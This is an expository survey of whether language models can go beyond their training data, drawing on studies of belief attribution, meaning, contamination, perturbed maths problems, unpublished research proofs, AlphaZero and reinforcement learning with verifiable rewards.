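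Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist criterion. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how social science experiments turned out. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They then checked whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

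Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that gains *r* points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when:

```
r·p − (1 − p) > 0,   which means   p > 1/(r + 1)
```

With *r* = 2, a model that maximises its expected score should take the bet if it gives the event a probability above one third. It should make the same choice if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

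For the most capable models, the inferred number correctly ranked pairs of held-back answers about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and often needed a higher probability to act when the problem was worded as a bet. Such wording effects were largely absent in the strongest model.

This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict their behaviour, at least in decisions of this kind. But a few lines of code that stored one probability per patient and compared it with a threshold would pass the same test perfectly, and few people would say that the code believed anything. An interpretationist can answer that attributing beliefs to such simple code adds little to our understanding of it, whereas beliefs attributed to a language model have to predict its behaviour on many subjects. Smolin and Wilder accept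 that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

They also had two models reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. A model's "belief" about a case therefore depends partly on what it has just written, not only on its training.

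### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) rejects the view that models are intelligent agents. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had earlier compared them to libraries and printing presses, a comparison that bibliotechnism develops. The 2025 article adds markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which both pass on and reorganise information. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data.

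One of the four co-authors, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, is blunter in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He denies that models have beliefs, desires or intentions, or that they reason or plan, and says that worrying about them becoming uncontrollable makes as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues. He bases this on how models produce text, but as Grzankowski and colleagues argue, that explanation and one in terms of beliefs can both be true.

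The comparison with markets does not support the strong claim. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, but perhaps none of them knew the price beforehand. Farrell and colleagues say that such summaries "go beyond the knowledge and decisions of individual people", and that models might find patterns in human culture that no single person can see.

Their view does lead them to expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the data or entirely new, because training rewards good performance on average. Farrell and Shalizi repeat this in *AI as Social Technology* and add that a model may give no sign that it is in such a situation. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against a strong version of this prediction, though models could still do better on familiar material.

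### The argument that outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models' sentences lack even borrowed meaning. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners take her to mean the cricket bat. Her intention therefore helps to determine what she said. They extend this to all words, since any string of letters could mean something else in another language. The intentions can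 be implicit, so speakers need not be able to describe them.

Their case for the second premise is weaker. They argue that a model gives "bat" the same list of numbers whether it is the animal or the cricket bat, so nothing inside the model could settle which one the word refers to. But the numbers are the same only when they enter the network. Each layer of a Transformer then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves soon differ from those in a sentence about cricket. They also argue that numbers inside a network have no fixed interpretation, and the mixing does not answer that objection.

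Other philosophers think that a word's history can take the place of a speaker's intention in determining what the word refers to. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, so she has said something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models can refer to Peano in the same way, because the name reaches them with a history of use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy at least implicitly intends to use the name as the website did. Someone who calls a pet aardvark Napoleon also got the name from other people, but isn't talking about the emperor. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects more directly that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to.

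Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against Lederman and Mahowald by imagining a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If this community had written the same training text, the model would have learned the same parameters and produced the same output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility.

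A photocopier would also make the same marks whether a page was in English or English*, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. The thought experiment therefore can't show by itself that models' sentences have none. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that a photocopy preserves the meaning of a particular text, while a model's new sentence has no original. The disagreement is about whether a new sentence such as "Plato was born in 1564" can have meaning just by inheriting its words and the way they are combined.

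Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meanings, and that this requires no mind or intention in the chatbot. They discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT claimed to be reading every word and quoted lines she had not written. People call such statements false or invented, which makes sense only if the words mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the statements are false on the meaning readers give them, so ordinary complaints about chatbots don't settle the matter.

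The two camps also look for different evidence. An interpretationist would stop attributing beliefs to a model if its answers became incoherent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need to find internal states that represent bats or Peano and that explain why the model writes what it does. Better answers alone may therefore persuade interpretationists but not Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act.

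### True, new and useful without a meaning of its own

Suppose a thermometer at an unstaffed weather station shows −71.3 °C. People gave the numerals and the unit their meaning, and the maker decided what the display would stand for. All of the reading's meaning is borrowed, yet the reading can be true, and we can learn something from it that nobody knew.

A language model can't take measurements, but it can calculate. If it writes that 8051 is 83 × 97, the digits get their meaning from people, but the model may have worked out the factors itself. If it writes a proof, a proof checker can verify it from the symbols alone, regardless of anyone's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald define bibliotechnism to include the further claim that cultural technologies only transmit existing information. Their defence of borrowed meaning doesn't support that part, since "Plato was born in 1564" borrows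 all its meaning but makes a claim that was not in the data.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye regard a chatbot's outputs as meaningless but accept that people can learn from them. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers assume the word "bat" refers to the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers supply "ersatz meaning". Readers could interpret a sentence found in an ant's trail in much the same way, but a chatbot's sentences are far more likely to be true.

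Whether a model's sentences have only borrowed meaning affects what kind of trust in it makes sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that if models assert nothing, their outputs are not testimony, and a reader who learns from one is not taking anybody's word for it. It would then be a mistake to trust a chatbot because it sounds sincere, but its record of being right would still be a good reason to trust it, as it is for a thermometer.

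## Recalled answers and learned procedures in reasoning

A model's record of right answers is a reason to trust it on similar questions. But how well it will do on less similar questions depends partly on how it reached those answers, which the record doesn't show.

A model can produce a correct answer by recalling it, filling in a familiar template or carrying out a general procedure. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem that illustrates the difference. A call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A model might recall that answer from a training text. It might put the numbers into a stored formula for problems with two prices. Or it might work out the cost of each stretch of the call and add them up, a procedure that works for any number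 of stretches.

All three methods give $31 here, but their answers differ once somebody changes the problem:

| Change to the problem | Recalled answer | Two-price template | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $31 | $31 | $31 |
| Prices of $0.80 and $0.40 | $31 (wrong) | $28 | $28 |
| A third price, $0.30, after 25 minutes | $31 (wrong) | $31 (wrong) | $24 |

The difference between a template and a procedure is one of degree. A template that can handle any number of price changes is a procedure for that family of problems, so one can only ask how far a problem can change before the answers become wrong.

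We cannot use the weak claim to determine which method a model used, because the stored answer, the template and the procedure all come from its training data. Ruis and colleagues' influence scores suggested that, for simple maths, documents explaining a method matter more than documents stating the answer. Researchers can also test more directly which method a model uses, by changing problems or writing new ones.

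### Changed names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues built their test from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 school maths problems from 2021. Models may well have trained on its questions and answers, a problem called contamination. The team turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the originals than they typically did on the new versions. The gap was negligible for OpenAI's GPT-4o and larger for several small models. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

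A second test added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, and by more than 65 percent for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Putting eight worked versions of the same problem in the prompt helped only some of the models.

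A model following a template would be likely to make the kiwi mistake, because nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used. Mirzadeh and colleagues went further and suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

"GSM-Symbolic" reports that the best and worst scores of Google's Gemma2-9B on 50 sets of 100 new problems were more than 12 points apart, and treats this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chance alone could produce a larger gap. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem, independently of the rest, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is about 18 points.

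Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. This difference accounted for half of the significant changes. The retest left out OpenAI's models and the irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't test the kiwi result. With 100 original problems, a real drop could still fail to reach significance.

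Faulty problems can also exaggerate a drop in accuracy on new versions. In one GSM8K problem, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". If that means 40 fewer than the 60 he has just bought, he ends up with 200 items. If it means 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, he ends up with 240. A model that has memorized the original will give the expected answer without resolving the ambiguity. On a new version, it may use either reading, and the grader will mark one sensible reading wrong. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly always right about the original when it solved the problem by writing code, but failed on 9 of 11 new versions. Kutakh attributes this to the code method, but the ambiguous wording could also have caused it.

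When it reasoned in words, Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, solved 97.9 percent of the originals and 96.6 percent of the new versions, over 1,000 pairs. It's tempting to conclude from such a small drop that the model recalled almost nothing, but that doesn't follow. Suppose it recalls the answers to a share *m* of the originals and solves any other problem with probability *q*:

```
score on originals     = m + (1 − m)q
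score on new versions  = q
```

With *q* = 0.966, a score of 0.979 on the originals gives *m* ≈ 0.38, so the model could have memorized more than a third of the answers. This estimate is very rough, since all the pairs come from 100 original problems, but it shows why to look at the score on the new versions rather than the size of the drop. That score measures how well the model does without recall, and here it was nearly perfect.

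Distracting clauses also do less harm than they did in 2024. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that irrelevant material made accuracy collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of maths problems in 13 ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent, while some open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored zero on some alterations.

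One recent result points the other way. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to several standard tests, and GPT-5.4's scores in its extended reasoning mode fell by almost 15 points on average. Its scores fell most on school maths. Typing errors change how a text splits into tokens, so the model may have misread the problems rather than lacked a method for solving them.

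### Changed rules

Changing the names and numbers in a problem doesn't change the method needed to solve it. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules instead in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on familiar and altered versions of 11 tasks. The altered tasks included addition in base nine, programming in a variant of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped.

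Addition in base nine carries at nine instead of ten. In 45 + 38, 5 plus 8 is thirteen, which is one nine and four, so the last digit is 4 and 1 carries to the next column. The answer is 84. A model that had only a template for ordinary addition would write 83.

The models got a fair number of the altered tasks right, but did consistently worse than on the familiar versions. Wu and colleagues included easier questions to check that a model had understood the new rule, such as which number comes next in the altered counting system. Misunderstood instructions therefore don't explain the whole decline. The models of 2023 seem to have had procedures that were partly general and partly tied to the usual rules.

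ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, is a loose modern counterpart to the tests by Wu and colleagues, since its rules are also unfamiliar. GPT-6 Astra scored high on these games, at a cost of $26,000 according to ARC Prize, which makes it hard to argue that current models depend on the rules they know from training. But the games give feedback after every move, while the models Wu and colleagues tested had to apply a new rule without any.

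### The "mirage" study

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial model trained on, so they can't be sure which problems are new to it. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small networks from scratch on data they made themselves. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, which often resemble a person's working.

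The data consisted of short strings of letters and two operations on them. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so MINT becomes ZVAG. The other moves the last letter to the front, so MINT becomes TMIN. The networks learned to write out the steps for two operations in a row, and were almost always right about combinations they had trained on. When the researchers left one combination out of the training data, accuracy on it fell to nearly zero, even though the network had trained on both operations. The networks also failed on strings of a different length. They often still wrote fluent steps that led to a wrong answer, and a little training on the new kind of problem usually fixed the failure.

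Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage that vanishes outside the range of the training data. Their study has an advantage over tests of commercial models because they decided what counted as outside the data before they looked at the results.

Tiny networks may be a poor stand-in for models with many billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. The data may matter even more than the size, since the network that learned addition modulo 113 was also tiny but found a general method. Zhao and colleagues used only two operations and a handful of combinations, so a network could fit the data perfectly by learning a fixed recipe for each combination, and training did little to favor a general rule. They showed that fluent steps don't prove a model has learned a general procedure, but they did not show that large models lack one.

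GPT-5.4's small losses in the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* when problems were presented differently suggest that the failures of Zhao and colleagues' networks under such changes don't carry over to the best large models. Nobody can keep a whole type of problem out of the training data of a finished commercial model, so the closest test on new problems is to use ones whose solutions nobody has published.

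### Problems without a published solution

Even an unpublished problem can resemble a published one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test that uses open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom follow the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the solution is in the literature and the model reproduces it. Towards the other, the model applies or recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They note that it can be hard to judge where a particular solution lies.

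*TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem, according to the abstract quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*. Removing web search and background papers made little difference to the systems' accuracy on average, which *TheoPhysEval* interprets as a sign that the systems had memorised much of the literature.

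That may be right, but the systems would be recalling background knowledge, which a physicist needs too. The answers themselves were not in the literature. The systems may also have worked out some of the background themselves, which the comparison can't distinguish from recall. The test also checks only final answers, which a model can sometimes reach by faulty steps.

### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians ask for complete proofs. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own research. For each question, a team member had already written a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had not posted it online or presented it in a talk.

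The team started with about 20 candidate questions and tried them on models from Google and OpenAI. If a model turned up an existing answer that the team hadn't known about, they dropped the question. They also switched off the setting that lets the companies train on users' chats, though Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They put encrypted answers online and gave the public about a week before releasing the key.

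Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that, in the team's own tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced correct proofs for only two of the ten questions. One was a variant of a theorem that the question's author, Joe Kileel, had published in 2024, although the model's proof differed from his. Tammy Kolda wrote the other question. The model's solution was better than hers, but she then searched the literature and found the main idea in an older paper.

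Recall didn't help with Martin Hairer's question. His website had a short sketch of a proof, which the team had missed, and a model recalled the sketch but cited it as if it were a detailed proof. When asked Lauren Williams's question, models often switched to a similar problem that she and two colleagues had already solved, which looks very much like applying a template to the wrong problem.

OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. OpenAI's chief scientist said six of the company's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, though mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI's staff had used feedback from human experts. First Proof did not formally grade any of the public's solutions.

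The June round was much stricter. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected problems from other mathematicians, with proofs of up to eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system except through a service that retained no data. Each contributor described in advance how new the argument was and how long it had taken to find. An independent expert then checked the human proof.

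Next, the team gave the candidate problems to versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a limit of 30 minutes. The team discarded two, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the remaining ten. This screening probably made the test harder for AI than a random sample of such problems would have been.

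The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the solutions, which carried random animal names to hide which system had written them. At least two referees read each solution, and each recommended one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two counted as a pass. A revision was minor only if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to make it without anyone checking the result.

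ProofCouncil, a program from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that calls several models many times, solved six of the ten problems and missed a seventh because of a technical fault. A similar program from UCLA solved five, as did OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself, and a program from Princeton solved one. Between them, the four solved seven problems.

The solutions ranged from close imitation to new arguments. Richard Schwartz had asked for a variant of his own theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof, and some followed it line by line and copied its labels without crediting him. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Most of the credit therefore belongs to his proof, which the systems had presumably learned from, though they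 still had to adapt the argument to a kind of map that his theorem doesn't cover.

ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes that had taken the three mathematicians who contributed it four to five weeks. Its proof took a different approach from theirs and included a stronger intermediate result. It relied on known tools, including a lemma that the human proof also used, but the referees judged the argument novel.

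Sucharit Sarkar's problem concerned a geometric object that he and his colleagues had only just defined. They spent two or three hours trying to prove that it always has a certain property, then looked for a counterexample and found one. All four systems, including the weakest, also found counterexamples. The definition appears to have been new, so the systems could hardly have recalled the answer. None of them made much progress on a problem by Larry Guth. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof relied on a theorem almost identical to the result it had to prove. It cited one of Guth's papers for the theorem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

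By October, the best systems could solve most problems of this kind. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems, and that Astra by itself solved seven for a total of $36. Each of the ten was solved by at least one system. The human proofs could now be as long as 12 pages, and the organisers deducted points for wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores as four for MerLean (another academic system), three for Anthropic's entry, and zero for a system built on an open-weight model. Anthropic's entry declined to answer five problems.

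Astra and the two academic systems could search the web, so some of their methods may have come from search results in the prompt rather than from training. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, which makes it harder to tell where its ideas came from. But the solutions were probably not on the web or in the training data, so these results are strong evidence against the third grade of the strong claim, that a model can't solve a problem whose solution was not in its data.

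### Unfamiliar problems are harder for people too

The systems in the June round did best on problems that resembled published results. This finding and the tests on altered problems and rules suggest that models generally do worse as problems become less familiar. People sometimes cite such a decline as proof that models only repeat what they have learned.

People's performance declines in the same way. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D alone or D and 3. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students the same puzzle with a rule about the drinking age for beer. About three-quarters solved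 it, while none solved the abstract version. The result is good evidence that people rely on familiar rules more than on general logic, but it doesn't show that they can solve only problems they have met before.

If the strong claim about ability were true and a model could do nothing beyond its training data, it would do no better than chance on any problem whose solution the data don't contain, and it would have almost no chance of guessing a correct research proof. A fall from 95 to 60 percent on unfamiliar problems would count against the claim, provided the problems really were new. The average still wouldn't show how the model got its answers, because it might have recalled some, used a template for others and worked out the rest. The strong claim was close to true for Zhao and colleagues' networks, which failed almost completely on a new combination of operations.

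## Reinforcement learning and data the model makes itself

Zhao and colleagues made every worked example their networks learned from. Much of current models' skill at mathematics and programming comes from a later kind of training, in which the model writes the examples and a program grades them. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a reward is a number that scores an attempt.

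They start with a pretrained model and a few thousand problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several different attempts at a problem, typically 8 or 16. The checker gives a 1 to each attempt whose final answer is right, or whose code passes every test, and a 0 to the rest. Nobody marks the working. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula by which a popular method, GRPO, turns these marks into "advantages":

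```
advantage = (mark − average mark of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's marks)
```

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm changes the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts a little more probable and those in the wrong attempts a little less probable. The updated model writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

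If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues point out that these are the problems on which it most needs to learn something new.

### Counting the model's own attempts as data

The model wrote the attempts, although people chose the problems, built the checker and wrote most of the pretraining text. The weak claim is still true, because the attempts depend on the model's parameters at the time, which depend on the pretraining text.

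The strong claim becomes empty if the model's own attempts count as training data, because even a new proof that the model found during reinforcement learning would then be part of that data. The claim therefore has to be about text that the model received from elsewhere.

The marks carry very little information. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model made eight attempts at each of about 7,500 problems and went through the whole set 20 times. That produced about 1.2 million yes-or-no marks, which together carry at most 1.2 million bits. A single book of 100,000 tokens can take more bits than that to store. Hardly any facts about the world can enter a model this way. New ability is not limited to the same extent, because it can also come from computation, and a model does a great deal of computation while writing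 its attempts.

More detailed rewards can give a model more information. In an experiment from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a particular film quotation about 0.5 percent of the time, and training with a pass-or-fail reward did not raise that rate. When the reward instead measured how few edits separated each attempt from the quotation, the rate rose to nearly 50 percent. This reward in effect contained the quotation, so it was a source of the output along with the training text.

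### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to look ahead and choose moves. The program plays both sides, and the network is trained on those games.

AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and began by moving at random. Within 24 hours it played all three games at a superhuman level, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It also beat the champion programs Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor, in Go. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, it won 28 and lost none.

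The language model that learned from weak chess players surpassed them partly because different players make different mistakes, which averaging can cancel out. AlphaZero learned without any human games. Its strategy came from the rules, the engineers' design and a vast amount of computation. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the rules of chess determine which moves are best, much as 8051 determines its factors. But it is a counterexample to the idea that a program can learn only what people have shown it.

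Board games suit this method unusually well because even players who move at random sometimes checkmate each other, so AlphaZero had wins and losses to learn from at the start. An untrained language model would practically never hit on a correct solution by chance. AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design worked for all three games, but that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

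*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a similar system for language models. The model invents its own programming exercises, and a computer runs each program to check that it works and to record its output. Each exercise leaves out the program, its input or its output, and the model has to supply the missing part. If the program reverses a list, for example, the model might have to predict that [3, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 3], find an input that produces [2, 1, 3], or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs.

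The "zero" in the name refers to the number of human-written exercises. The algorithm still requires a pretrained model, which has already learned the programming language and how to describe a task in words from text that people wrote. Running the programs determines which answers are right, as the rules of chess determine who wins, but without pretraining the model would almost never write a program that runs.

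### Pass@k and the base model

Since reinforcement learning for language models starts from a pretrained model, it may only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. To find out, researchers compare the trained model with the model it started from, called the base model, and give both many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

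```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is about 92 percent. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, pass@256 is about 0.03 percent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on six collections of maths problems, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It also tested other models on programming and on maths problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. Base models could also solve nearly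 all the AIME 2024 problems that their trained versions could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make models find correct solutions more efficiently but add no new kinds of reasoning.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Answers in AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked them at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64 percent. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest AIME problems that the base model had answered correctly. They left out one unclear case, and for five of the other six they found at least one attempt with valid reasoning. The programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by luck, showed the same pattern as the maths.

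Later work supports part of their conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the early improvement came from learning to format answers as the checker expected, but another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent even under lenient marking. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that this kind of training changed what models wrote without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

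Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it could then solve problems that its base model could not. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested two versions of this 1.5-billion-parameter model with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model solved 96 percent at the first attempt and the base model only 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On three other sets of puzzles, the first version stayed ahead of the base model even at the largest number of attempts tested. Across 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model solved.

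Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for such losses. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance per attempt is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. In one of their runs, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised average pass@1 on two tests from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had.

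They then concentrated the training on problems the model rarely or never solved. They also penalised wrong attempts even when the whole group had failed, so that the model could learn from those groups too. This raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53 to 63 percent, or three more problems out of 30, and the trained model at least matched the base model on three other tests. The decline that Yue and colleagues observed is therefore real, but it does not show that the training added nothing.

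### How small a probability still counts?

A language model gives every string some probability, so in one sense any base model could already produce any solution. The table shows how little this means when the probability is small:

| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@256 | Attempts needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | about 690,000 |
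| 1 in 10²⁰ | practically 0 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ |

At a million attempts a second, the attempts in the last row would take about two million years. If such a model already had the ability, then an untrained network can already prove every theorem in mathematics. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce the right reasoning, and rest their case on base models that succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts. That is a reasonable standard, but it makes whether a model "could already do it" depend on how many attempts it is allowed.

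The same point applies to a formal result described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026): a family of these methods can make no progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answer. Strictly speaking, this condition almost never holds for a language model. In practice, progress depends on whether a correct attempt turns up during training.

A very unlikely solution can become much more likely even if the model never practises the whole task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.3, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Raising the probability for each step to 0.7 raises the probability of solving the problem to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which is about 69 times as high.

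Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single steps in four specially built systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that the base models had failed 128 times, 22.6 percent became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of about 60 percent. They call this a new capability. But a model with a success rate of 0.0024 on a problem would have about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). By the standard of Yue and colleagues, that model could already solve the problem, so the two groups can disagree about whether the capability is new even if they agree on every measurement.

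*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on tasks that combine several skills, because practising the skills separately may not teach a model to combine them, and training on the combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

### Procedures that the base model did not use

Better evidence of new abilities comes from experiments in which researchers know what the base model has seen. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old computer game. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the puzzles of one type in 128 attempts each. Training with pass-or-fail marks produced no improvement, as the GRPO formula predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched back to pass or fail.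 For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 percent of the programs worked. The model then suddenly began to succeed, and eventually solved all the test puzzles within 128 attempts. In other programming tasks, the skills carried over to harder and combined problems, but much less well to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

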